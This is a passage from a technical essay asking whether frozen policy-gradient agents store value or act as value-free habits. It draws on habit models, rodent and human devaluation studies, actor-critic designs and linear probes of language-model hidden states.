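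*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) draws a related distinction in psychology between model-free learners, whose cues acquire cached representations of past reward, and habitual learners, who respond to simple cue-response associations. The paper adds that reward is thought to influence how quickly these associations form. A plain policy gradient actor fits the description of a habitual learner fairly well. Reward determined how strong the link between lever and press became, but that strength is not an estimate of reward.

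Hayden and Niv mainly question whether the brain assigns each item, such as an apple or an orange, a worth on a single scale that applies to all goods. They explicitly distinguish the worth of one item or event from the expected sum of future rewards, which V and Q estimate, and they accept that reinforcement learning needs some common unit for adding up rewards. Their argument against economic value could therefore succeed without ruling out cached values of the kind that Daw and colleagues describe. Their discussion of the actor-critic is more relevant to a frozen actor. They say the actor's weights cannot be read as action values, and the critic cannot supply those values either, because V averages over the available actions.

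They also cite a result in which people's preferences did not match values on a common scale. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When the options were later shown in new pairs, people tended to choose the less punishing option over the less rewarding one, although an option that sometimes brings a reward is clearly worth more than one that sometimes brings a punishment.

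An actor can make the same mistake. Suppose one box has the usual levers, worth 1 and 0.5, and a second box has levers worth −0.5 and −1. The advantages are the same in both boxes, so training produces the same preferences. With entropy regularisation at τ = 0.25, the preferences settle at 1 for the better lever in each box and −1 for the worse. Now put the lever worth 0.5 next to the lever worth −0.5. If the preferences carry over to the new pair, the actor chooses the lever worth −0.5 88 per cent of the time, whereas a cache of action values would favour the lever worth 0.5. The actor stored accurate differences, but only for the choices it met in training.

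Brain imaging has given some support to the idea that people learn in this relative way. Li and Daw (2011) observe in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update* that people could learn different quantities from similar prediction errors, so finding these errors in the brain does not settle which quantity they are learning. Li and Daw had people choose between two options that paid with different probabilities, then showed them what both would have paid. If both pay, someone learning a value for each option should raise any estimate that was too low, while someone learning only a preference should leave it unchanged, since neither option did better. Hayden and Niv report that the participants' choices and the signals in the striatum both suggested that they were adjusting the two options in opposite directions, as a learner of relative preferences would.

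Other imaging results complicate this picture. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* found a striatal signal that rose with the relative outcome and fell with the relative value that people expected. What people learn can therefore be relative and still behave like an estimate, because they compare outcomes with it. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* found striatal signals that matched prediction errors for action values in participants who learned well, although one cluster in the ventral striatum fell just short of significance.

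Evidence from behavioural modelling is also mixed. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared a REINFORCE-type policy learner with a value learner that had the same number of free parameters, and the policy learner fitted the behaviour of nine mice better. For people, a different kind of model may be better than either. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants and found that a fast working memory combined with a slower, habit-like process explained learning best. Collins concludes that neither process works like standard reinforcement learning. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question models in which people gradually update scalar predictions of reward, and find that successful models need more flexible memories of the past.

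These studies help us judge whether brains learn the way an actor does, but not what an artificial actor has stored, because we already know its learning rule. For the question of what it has stored, the juice example and the reversed preference between boxes matter more than the imaging.

### Does learning from value put value in the actor?

Fox and Loewenstein reply that policy gradient methods are not value-free, because they need value to learn. Even a REINFORCE agent, which has no critic, estimates an action's value from the rewards that follow it.

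Fox and Loewenstein call value of this kind "volatile", because the agent does not keep it between episodes and cannot consult it when acting. They say value-based methods do the reverse, keeping a lasting estimate of value and deriving a policy from it when needed. On their view, both kinds of agent evaluate and improve their behaviour, but they differ in whether they store the policy or the value estimate. An actor-critic stores both the policy and the value estimate during training.

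Fox and Loewenstein also dispute the claim that policy gradient models are simpler. These models may have fewer free parameters to fit to behaviour, but a REINFORCE-like agent has to remember a whole sequence of states, actions and rewards before it can learn from it, while a value-based agent can learn from each step as it happens. They conclude that the model of an animal should be the entire algorithm, including the parts that update the networks, not just the network that selects actions.

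This is a good objection to describing an animal's learning as value-free. A rat goes on learning during the extinction test, so whatever evaluates its behaviour is still part of the rat. But the objection doesn't apply to an agent that has stopped learning. A deployed frozen actor only takes in an observation, computes preferences and draws an action. It computes no returns or prediction errors and makes no updates. If we count every component, as Fox and Loewenstein advise, we find none that evaluates behaviour.

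Their argument still applies to the actor's history. An explanation of why the actor prefers pressing has to mention estimates of future reward, because those estimates produced the preference. But a preference can result from value estimates without being a value estimate itself, as with the actor whose preference ended at 5 for a lever that gave a reward of 1. The argument would apply again if engineers resumed training, since the agent would need a new source of value estimates, such as a saved critic, a blank critic or fresh returns.

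### Where value sits in other deployed agents

The effect of stopping learning depends on the algorithm. The table compares six common designs, ignoring any value information that a policy network's inner layers may hold. DQN (deep Q-network) is the value-based method DeepMind used to train agents to play Atari games. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an entropy-regularised method that engineers often use for robot control. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches through possible moves before it plays.

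| Algorithm | Source of value during training | What chooses actions at deployment | Where value sits at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | A network that estimates Q for each action | The same network, by taking the action with the highest Q | In the network that chooses |
| REINFORCE | Rewards collected after each action | The policy | No separate estimate; past returns shaped the preferences |
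| PPO | A critic that estimates V, combined with collected rewards | The policy | No separate estimate once the critic is gone; past advantages shaped the preferences |
| SAC | Critics that estimate Q, including future entropy rewards | The policy | No separate estimate once the critics are gone; log-probabilities approximate differences in Q |
| GRPO | Scores for several answers to the same prompt | The policy | No separate estimate; relative scores shaped the preferences |
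| AlphaZero-style search | A network that predicts the result of the game | A search that uses both a policy and a value estimate | In the value estimate that the search consults |

DQN is the clearest case of a cache. A deployed DQN agent stores an estimate of the future reward from each action, but the estimate doesn't specify which outcome the reward would come from. The agent chooses by comparing these estimates, and it still has them when its weights are frozen. A DQN agent and a PPO agent could therefore behave identically at the two levers even though only the DQN agent stores the values 1 and 0.5.

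SAC comes closest to the entropy-regularised ideal. Its training pushes the policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), a form from which an observer can recover differences in Q. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, the policy is usually a bell-shaped distribution, perhaps squeezed to fit the motor's limits, and this shape limits how well it can match the critics' values. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, a single bell curve may cover only one of those routes. Many versions of SAC also adjust τ during training, so an observer would need its final value. Engineers often have the deployed robot take the centre of the distribution every time, so its behaviour no longer reveals the probabilities, although the network still computes them.

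GRPO loses information that PPO can retain. In its original form, GRPO subtracts a group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 1 and two score 0.9. The better answers receive an advantage of 1 and the worse ones an advantage of −1. If the worse answers had scored 0 instead, the advantages would have been the same. The size of the reward difference is therefore lost before the policy is updated, and it can't be recovered even from a complete record of the advantages.

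AlphaZero combines cached values with search. At each move, it searches possible continuations and uses its network to estimate the likely result from the positions where the search stops. It computes the value of the current move afresh, but the estimates for those later positions are cached. If AlphaZero chose moves using only the policy part of its network, without search, it would use no value estimates and would be a frozen actor.

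## Is the actor a value-free habit?

The preferences of a plain policy gradient actor do not estimate reward, so the cached-value account fits them badly. The value-free account does not fully fit either, because reward affects what the actor learns. However, the actor's learning rule shares a term with the rule for repetition, and the two rules make the same update under some conditions.

### The repetition model

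Miller and colleagues combine a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter that divides control between them. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, sets out the equations for a single kind of reward. After every choice, the habit controller updates a habit strength H for each action:

H(a) ← H(a) + α_H (x(a) − H(a))

Here x(a) is 1 for the action the agent just took and 0 for the others, and α_H is a learning rate. The rule has no reward term. The difference x(a) − H(a) is the action prediction error, which is large when the agent takes an action it rarely takes in that situation.

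If a rat presses on 80 per cent of trials, its habit strength for pressing settles near 0.8. Habit strength is therefore an error-correcting estimate, like a cached value, but it estimates how often the agent takes the action. It also stays between 0 and 1, whereas a policy gradient actor's preferences can grow without limit.

The goal-directed controller learns how much reward each action brings. When the agent takes action a and receives reward R, the update is

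Q(a) ← Q(a) + α_Q (R − Q(a))

On its own, this would be an ordinary cached value. But in the original model, the goal-directed controller tracks each kind of reward separately, so its values can change as soon as the animal stops wanting one of those rewards.

The arbiter computes two numbers. The first, g, measures how much the agent's choice matters for reward. It is the standard deviation of the action values, with each action weighted by its probability. The second, u, measures how unequal the habit strengths are, as the square root of their summed squared deviations from the mean. The arbiter turns these into a weight w for the habit controller:

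w = 1/(1 + exp(w_g g − w_u u − w₀))

The constants w_g, w_u and w₀ set how strongly each number counts and whether the arbiter leans towards habit from the start. Each action then gets a drive,

D(a) = w β_H H(a) + (1 − w) β_Q Q(a)

where β_H and β_Q are scaling constants, and the softmax rule turns the drives into probabilities. Control moves towards habit when the agent has a strongly one-sided history of choices, or when its choices make little difference to reward.

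### What the model reproduces

Suppose a rat can press a lever or do something else, and has learned that pressing is worth 1 and the alternative 0. Let α_H be 0.01, w₀ be 0 and the other four constants be 5. The table compares the rat after 22 and after 300 consecutive presses, then shows what happens when its goal-directed value for pressing drops to 0.

| Presses in training | Habit strength for pressing | Weight on habit | Probability of pressing | Probability after devaluation |
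|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 96% | 66% |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 99% | 99% |

Before devaluation, the two rats behave almost identically. Afterwards, the one with little training presses much less, while the overtrained one keeps pressing. This pattern matches Adams's 1982 result, although the habit controller never responded to a pellet. Reward mattered early on, when the goal-directed controller produced the presses that the habit controller then copied. This copying is central to *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in which the habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system chose.

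The same chapter simulates a reversal. For 1,000 trials, action A brings reward with probability 0.5 and action B never does, and then the probabilities swap. The goal-directed controller soon learns that B is better. The habit controller keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time, and each further choice of A strengthens that preference. The policy gradient actor at the two levers was also slow to reverse, but every correction after the swap favoured the better lever.

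Contingency degradation distinguishes the accounts more clearly. When free pellets arrive as often as earned ones, the rat still experiences outcomes, so a learner that stores action values should notice the change. Collingwood recounts an argument, first made by Dezfouli and Balleine and taken up by Miller and colleagues, that such a learner should find that pressing only delays reward and that doing nothing is worth more. Overtrained rats that keep pressing are therefore a problem for the cached-value account but not for the repetition model, in which free pellets leave habit strength unchanged.

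A policy gradient actor resembles the repetition model here even while it is still learning. If pressing and waiting now have the same value, each has an advantage of zero, so the average update is zero and the actor keeps whatever preference for pressing it had built up. An agent choosing by stored action values of 0.5 and 0.5 would instead be indifferent. An entropy bonus would slowly return the actor to even odds. So would any drawback to pressing, such as effort or a delay in eating, because it would make the advantage of pressing negative.

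For reward schedules, Miller and colleagues extended the model so that an action is a rate of pressing. On an interval schedule, pressing faster earns hardly any more food, so the different rates have similar values, g is small and the arbiter gives more weight to habit. On a ratio schedule, the rates differ in value and the goal-directed controller retains more control. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports that rats trained on ratio schedules remained goal-directed, and that this control even appeared to strengthen with time. The persistence of goal-directed control is consistent with the arbiter, but its apparent strengthening is hard to explain with a model in which every press also adds to the habit.

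### Three meanings of "value-free"

Researchers use "value-free" for at least three properties. Miller and colleagues mean that a habit is learned without reward. Bennett and colleagues, who argue that policy gradient models explain much of animal choice, mean that the agent is trained with reward but acts without stored action values. In work on language models, the term can mean just that training used no learned critic, as with GRPO. The table applies the three meanings to four agents.

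| Agent | Learned without reward | Acts without stored value | Trained without a learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition habit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| PPO actor | No | Yes, except perhaps where actions are nearly equal in value | No |
| DQN agent | No | No | No |

A frozen PPO actor is therefore value-free in roughly Bennett and colleagues' sense, but not in either of the other two senses. GRPO is no closer to habit in Miller and colleagues' sense, because each answer's score still determines which answers become more likely.

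### One punished choice

A single bad outcome shows the difference between learning from reward and learning from repetition. An agent has two actions and even odds. It takes one of them and receives a reward of −1, when the critic had predicted V = 0. For a softmax actor with one preference per action, the policy gradient update is

h(a) ← h(a) + η δ (x(a) − π(a|s))

with δ the prediction error and x(a) again 1 for the action taken and 0 for the other. With η = 0.1 and δ = −1, the preference for the punished action falls by 0.05 and the other rises by 0.05. The probability of the punished action drops from 0.50 to about 0.475.

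Under the repetition rule, with the same learning rate and both habit strengths starting at 0.5, the punished action's strength rises to 0.55 and the other's falls to 0.45. If these strengths served as preferences, the probability of choosing the punished action would rise to about 0.525. A reward of +1 or 0 would have produced the same increase.

The term in brackets is an action prediction error in both rules. The actor's rule measures it against the current policy and the habit rule measures it against past frequency, but the larger difference is that the actor's rule multiplies it by δ. Through δ, reward determines whether the actor becomes more or less likely to repeat the action it just took, and by how much.

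Miller and colleagues' full model can still learn from the punishment through its goal-directed controller. If that controller also has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with both values at 0, the value of the punished action becomes −0.1. With equal scaling constants and equal weights on habit and goal, this cancels the change in habit strength, and the agent remains equally likely to choose either action. With more weight on habit, it would become more likely to repeat the punished action.

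*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reviews experiments in which a lever kept delivering food that rats no longer wanted. Rats with extensive training stopped pressing about as quickly as rats with moderate training. Damaging or inactivating the brain network behind goal-directed control weakened this decline in pressing, and the rats kept pressing for food they would not eat. If a cached value had been driving the habit, a few negative prediction errors should have lowered that value without help from the goal-directed system. The result therefore favours the view that habits repeat past actions without relying on cached value, unless the damage also impaired the learning of cached values. An actor still in training would press less, as a cached-value learner would, while a frozen actor would keep pressing only because its weights no longer change.

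### When reward training turns into repetition

The two rules become the same if the factor δ is the same positive number on every trial. Suppose both levers give a reward of 1 and the agent learns from the raw reward, without a baseline. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose either lever, choosing one raises the probability of choosing it again from 0.50 to about 0.525, just as under the repetition rule. Ten choices of the same lever in a row would raise it to 0.69. Neither lever is better, so the agent is only becoming more likely to repeat what it did before.

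The baseline identity still holds, and the average update is zero. In any single run, though, the preferences drift because nothing returns them to even odds. After 100 choices with η = 0.1, the typical gap between them is roughly 1, so the agent chooses one of two identical levers about 73 per cent of the time. The gap tends to grow as training continues, and if engineers then freeze the actor, it keeps a preference that arose by chance.

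The kind of gradient step affects how firmly chance locks in an action. Ordinary steps shrink as the probability of choosing the favoured lever approaches 1, so the agent eventually tries the other lever again, although the wait can be very long. A natural gradient step estimated from one choice divides the update by the probability of the action, so the favoured lever's steps don't shrink. With natural gradient steps and η = 0.1, once the gap reaches 5, the agent has about a 93 per cent chance of never choosing the other lever again.

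A critic with V = 1 removes the effect because every prediction error is zero. A critic that starts at V = 0 and has to learn the reward removes only part of it. With a learning rate of 0.1, its early errors typically leave a gap of about 0.23, or odds of 56 to 44. The actor keeps this gap after the critic becomes accurate. GRPO prevents the lock-in by subtracting the group's average score, so if every answer scores 1, no answer becomes more likely.

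The sign of the reward also matters. If both levers give a reward of −1 and there is no baseline, each choice lowers its own probability, so the agent tends to alternate. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore make the same algorithm repeat its choices or alternate between them, even though the constant doesn't change which policy is best. Perseveration in a trained actor is weak evidence that it learned by repetition in Miller and colleagues' sense, since reward training with a poor baseline can also produce perseveration.

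### Evidence from people

If habits are cached values, people who rely more on cached values in learning should be more likely to keep working for a devalued outcome. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this in two online experiments in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. In the first, 90 people repeatedly chose between two images. Each image led to its own second screen on 70 per cent of trials and to the other image's screen on the remaining 30 per cent. The second screen sometimes paid a coin. A person who learns only from reward tends to repeat any choice that a coin followed, whereas a person who uses a model of the task tends to switch if the coin came after a rare transition, because the other image is more likely to lead back to the screen that paid. These tendencies gave each participant a model-free score and a model-based score.

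The participants played one such game for gold coins and another for silver. After 200 trials, Gillan and colleagues told them that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. Each choice still cost one cent, and the screen no longer showed results. Some people stopped playing for the worthless coins, and others played for them as often as for the valuable ones. When participants could collect coins freely, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, so most had understood the change.

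Model-based scores predicted who stopped, but model-free scores did not. A second experiment, in which 95 people chose between a valuable and a worthless coin, gave the same result. This counts against the view that habits come from cached values, although a null result can't exclude a weak link. The scores themselves are also open to doubt. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that a person planning with a wrong model of this task can look partly model-free.

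The study supports the repetition account less than it appears to. In the first experiment, Gillan and colleagues also estimated each person's tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward, and found no significant relation between that tendency and sensitivity to devaluation. In the second, people who were more sensitive to devaluation repeated their choices more, the opposite of what we would expect if habits were simply repetition. The test mainly detected whether people planned. As Gillan and colleagues acknowledge, devaluation cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control.

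Experiments that vary repetition directly give more support to the idea of a value-free habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often people made a response independently of how much it was worth. More frequent choices in training produced stronger habits at test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. Yet extensive training does not reliably make people insensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that tried to do this and failed.

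Collins's reanalysis of human learning data gives repetition a larger role, favouring working memory plus a habit-like process over reinforcement learning. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises how the two work together. Working memory tracks whether outcomes were good or bad, but it holds little and forgets quickly. The habit-like process strengthens the link between a stimulus and an action whether the outcome is good or bad. Working memory steers people towards correct actions, and the habit-like process stores what they do most often, so they can still favour a correct action after the memory has faded.

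Together, the two processes look like a reinforcement learner. Collins's finding concerns tasks in which people learn which action goes with each stimulus, and it may not extend to long sequences where reward comes much later. But it shows that a store that reward never updated can hold a good policy, if something sensitive to reward chose the actions the store copied.

Engineers build value-free policies when they train a network to imitate another agent. The usual update is the action prediction error alone, x(a) − π(a|s), with the teacher's action in place of the network's own. Before applying PPO, OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way on answers that people had written. The deployed model therefore mixes preferences shaped by reward with preferences learned by imitation. The imitated preferences are value-free in Miller and colleagues' sense, except that the model learned them from someone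 else's actions.

Brain recordings suggest that animals may also have a teaching signal for repetition. Collingwood fitted several models to dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum in mice, and action prediction errors matched it better than reward prediction errors. The data came from Greenstreet and colleagues, who proposed in a 2025 study that this signal teaches without value. According to Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding*, the team is now testing whether disrupting the signal prevents habits from forming. If it does, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation.

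### Are habits single responses?

Balleine and Dezfouli dispute an assumption shared by the repetition model and the cached-value account, that a habit is one response to one situation. They argue that practice joins actions into sequences, or chunks. An overtrained rat may turn to the lever, press it, go to the tray and put its head in as a single unit. The rat evaluates the whole unit before starting, then runs through it without checking the consequence of each step. Devaluing an outcome inside the sequence does not affect the press, because the rat no longer considers that outcome separately. The goal-directed system still selects the sequence, so habit and planning cooperate, and no arbiter has to choose between them. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that it is unknown whether the brain contains such an arbiter.

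They also object to identifying habits by a failure to respond to devaluation. This method infers a habit from finding no difference between two groups, but rats that were confused or had forgotten which food the lever produced would give the same result. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a faulty devaluation can also mislead, because it is reasonable for a rat to keep working for an outcome that retains some of its worth.

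Some of the evidence for chunking comes from rats that pressed a lever for food. Presses that led straight into an approach to the tray were less sensitive to devaluation than presses on their own. Balleine and Dezfouli also gave people a two-stage task with a choice at each stage. After a rewarded trial, people who repeated their first choice tended to repeat the second, even when a rare transition had put them in a different situation. They made the second choice in under 379 milliseconds when it completed the sequence, and took more than 437 milliseconds when it did not. A model with sequences predicted both choices, while mixtures of planning and cached values predicted only the first. This result is stronger evidence against cached values than against repetition, which was not among the models compared.

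Repetition and chunking are also compatible, since repetition could strengthen a whole sequence. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people who had practised a sequence had to respond within 600 milliseconds. Models in which the habit grew with repetition fitted their choices better than models without this growth. At least half of the participants also adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it suited their current goal. This is closer to the cooperation between habitual and goal-directed control that Balleine and Dezfouli describe than to a simple competition between them.

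An ordinary actor chooses again after every action, so its next choice can change if the tray turns out to be blocked. Some robot policies output several actions at once, and these sequences resemble a chunk, because the robot carries out the later actions without consulting the policy again.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, partly address the problem of the null result. They trained rats to make one response to one stimulus and a different response to another, with the same food for both. The rats' responding was insensitive to devaluation but remained specific to each stimulus, which confusion would not explain. This is positive evidence that the stimuli control the responses, but it doesn't identify what links each stimulus to its response. A repetition habit, a DQN agent with stored action values and a frozen PPO actor could all pass this test.

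## Does the actor's network still carry value information?

Researchers can look inside a frozen actor's network as well as test its behaviour. The network turns each observation into intermediate numbers, called features or hidden states, and then computes the preferences from them. These features may contain information that the preferences leave out, so researchers might be able to read a state's value from them even though the policy does not determine that value.

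### Shared and separate networks

In the shared design, one of the two main ways to build an actor-critic, a single network computes features that feed two small output layers, called heads. The policy head turns the features into preferences, and the value head turns them into an estimate of V. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a shared network to control a robot gripper. It computed 64 features, which one head used to choose among seven movements and the other used to estimate value. A linear value head on 64 features has 64 weights and a constant, so removing the critic deletes 65 numbers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

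The features of such a network still contain the information the critic used to estimate value. The estimate was a weighted sum, V = w·z + b, where z is the list of features, w the head's weights and b the constant. Deleting w and b does not change z. Anyone who can record the features and the rewards that follow can fit new weights that estimate value about as well as the old ones.

When the critic is a separate network, engineers remove all of it before deployment. In this design, basic PPO training does not adjust the actor's features to predict value. A separate critic can also receive different observations from the actor. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to control a robot arm by writing code. During training in simulation, the critic received 36 numbers describing exact positions, grasps and progress, while the policy worked from camera images and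 text reports. They removed the critic before testing, so any value information still in the agent must be in the policy's layers.

Phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO, can keep the actor and critic in separate networks while periodically training the actor's features to predict value through an extra head. During this phase, it penalises changes in the action probabilities. The method therefore depends on the actor's network being able to encode value information while its action probabilities stay almost the same.

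### What an ideal actor needs

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The paper defines the ideal features as the smallest set that allows the best possible performance. The actor needs only one feature with two settings, "accept" and "reject".

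Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and a mistake earns 0, without discounting. With three parts left, the best policy will earn 3, whether the next part is sound or defective. The critic's ideal features therefore track how many parts remain and ignore the condition of the current one. An actor that received only these features could not tell sound parts from defective ones, and Garcin and colleagues point out that its best response would be to reject everything, because that at least keeps the episode going. If defects are equally common throughout, knowing whether to accept the current part doesn't help predict how many parts remain, so the ideal actor's features contain no value information.

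This ideal actor only has to pick the best action. An entropy-regularised actor also has to set the right probabilities, which may require some value information. With three parts left, rejecting a defective part leads to a total of 3, while accepting it ends the episode with 0. With one part left, the totals are 1 and 0. The preference gap at the optimum is the difference in action value divided by τ, so if τ is small the gap is about three times as large in the first case. The actor should therefore reject the same defective part with higher probability when more parts remain, which requires features that track the number left. For a sound part, accepting is better than rejecting by 1 however many remain, so the actor doesn't need to know the number.

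### Value information in game-playing agents

Garcin and colleagues measured how far real actors resemble the ideal one. They trained agents with PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close relative of PPG that uses delayed value targets. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. After training, the researchers sampled 4,096 moments of play and recorded the features and the return, which is the discounted reward the agent went on to collect in that episode. They then estimated the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the return.

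With PPO, the separate actor's features contained 37 per cent more information about the return than a shared network's features did, and the separate critic's contained 41 per cent more. The actor's gain is surprising because the shared features were trained to predict value and the separate actor's were not. However, the separate actor's features contained 96 per cent less information about the features at the next step. In this respect they were closer to the ideal actor's features, which contain no such information in the assembly-line example.

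One possible explanation is that the critic's knowledge passes to the actor through the advantages and makes the actor better at extracting value information from what it observes. Another is that the critic affects which situations the agent visits. If the policy learns to seek out situations whose images reveal more about value, the actor's features will contain more value information simply because the images do.

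To tell these apart, Garcin and colleagues divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the observations. This share was 89.3 per cent for the shared network and 90.1 per cent for the separate actor, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the change was not significant. For example, if the shared agent's observations contained 10 units of value information and its features 9, the separate agent's observations would contain about 13.7 and its features 12.3. The features would then contain 37 per cent more value information, but still 90 per cent of what was in the observations.

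They also trained the separate critic with an extra objective, MICo, that arranges the critic's features by differences in value. In most cases the observations then contained more value information, but the PPO actor's share rose only from 90 to 94 per cent, again not a significant change. Both comparisons favour the explanation based on the data the agent collects, though they don't rule out a small transfer from the critic. They apply only to PPO, because PPG and DCPG deliberately put value information into the actor's features.

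A share of 90 per cent also doesn't show that the actor learned to represent value. The images themselves contain information about the return, and even an untrained network passes on whatever its layers don't discard. The separate PPG actor, which was trained to predict value, had a share of 94 per cent, hardly more than PPO's.

The gripper experiment by McInroe and colleagues shows that a policy's features can reflect reward even when the policy is untrained. They trained a separate network to compress camera images into short codes, then fed these codes to a policy with random weights. In plots of the policy's features, situations with similar rewards were close together. This happened with four ways of drawing the random weights, but not when an untrained policy received the raw images. The reward depended on the gripper's distance from the object, and the codes probably preserved that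 distance. The plots cover immediate reward, not expected future reward, but they show why researchers should compare a trained actor with an untrained one before concluding that it learned to represent value.

More value information does not reliably improve an actor. When Garcin and colleagues applied MICo to the actor, its features usually contained more value information, but its scores generally fell. Training the actor's features to predict how the environment changes generally reduced their value information and tended to improve scores with PPG and DCPG. But value information and scores both rose when PPG trained the actor to predict value on larger and more varied batches. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, whether or not it concerns value.

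### Expected reward in a language model's hidden states

Mutual information measures how much information the features contain, but not how easily it can be extracted. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs were hidden states from one layer of a language model, averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the model's reasoning, and the average entropy of the model's token choices. The researchers fitted the probe to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so that it would learn to predict the model's expected reward on the prompt rather than the reward of the response that supplied its inputs.

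They compared the probe with a separate critic that began as a copy of the language model and was trained on the same 4,096 examples. For each new prompt, both predicted the average score, between 0 and 1, of eight responses. The table gives the results on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correlation, probe | Correlation, critic | Mean error, probe | Mean error, critic |
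|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.870 | 0.676 | 0.141 | 0.262 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.834 | 0.723 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.784 | 0.441 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.661 | 0.495 | 0.206 | 0.241 |

Choi and colleagues tested the same four models on five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations and the lower error in 16.

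The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the critic received only the prompt while the probe also received information about a response. In a follow-up test on Qwen3-4B, a probe that used only the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.57, below the critic's 0.68 in the table. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since the full probe reached 0.83 in similar follow-up tests and 0.87 in the table. Hidden states from the reasoning alone gave 0.82, and entropy alone gave 0.78.

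Choi and colleagues then used the probe in place of a critic during training, in a method called POISE. A baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated, but a prediction made from a response depends on that response. POISE therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses the prediction from each as the baseline for the other. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1 per cent after training with POISE and 49.3 per cent after PPO with a full-sized critic. When each response supplied its own baseline, the average was 40.7 per cent. A language model can therefore contain enough information to replace its critic in training. However, the probe's predictions affect only the updates that follow, since the model does not use them when it chooses a token.

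This kind of value information doesn't have to come from a critic. DeepSeek trained the two distilled models in the table to imitate a larger model's answers. They had no reinforcement learning stage of their own, so no critic had corrected them, but the probe still predicted their expected reward well.

The probe also supplies the level of value, which the model lacks. If every reward were 10 higher, a frozen model's hidden states would not change, but a probe fitted to the new rewards would predict 10 higher.

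### Decodable value and used value

Value is decodable if an observer can read it from the actor's features, and used if it affects the agent's choices. A probe can show only that value is decodable, and it may succeed by reading something correlated with value instead.

The probe may be detecting difficulty rather than value. A model tends to be less certain of its tokens on problems it will get wrong, which would explain why entropy alone predicted reward so well. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, expected reward equals the chance of success, so probes for difficulty and value would give the same readings. To separate the two, researchers would need problems that are equally hard but earned different rewards during training.

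Elapsed time is another, and Fan and colleagues document it in their robot agent. The policy can make at most 60 requests per episode, each of which is one call to the language model. A linear probe on the hidden states of an earlier 9-billion-parameter policy recovered the number of the current request, accounting for 80 per cent of its variation. When Fan and colleagues gave these hidden states to the critic, 35 per cent of all credit, positive or negative, went to requests in which the robot looked at the scene without moving anything, compared with 1.3 per cent for a critic that used physical measurements.

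Counts of the policy's own actions, such as failed calls, caused a similar problem. They made the critic better at predicting success. Among attempts from the same starting point, before the robot had grasped anything, the critic's chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one rose from 77 to 86 per cent. But its guidance about individual actions got worse, because the counts acted as proxies for elapsed time and the critic began to assign negative credit to requests that only looked at the scene.

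When an episode has a time limit, elapsed time affects value because an agent with little time left is less likely to finish. But elapsed time is the same for every action available at a given moment, so unless it changes how much better one action is than another, it contributes only to V, which cancels out when the agent compares actions. A probe could therefore decode V accurately from an actor that never uses it. Such a value would not meet the condition that the agent consults a cached value when choosing.

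### What an intervention would have to show

Showing that an actor uses decodable value requires changing the features and observing whether its choices change. For the last layer, the effect can be calculated exactly. If the policy head gives each action a preference of w_a·z plus a constant, then adding d to the features changes the gap between left and right by

(w_left − w_right)·d

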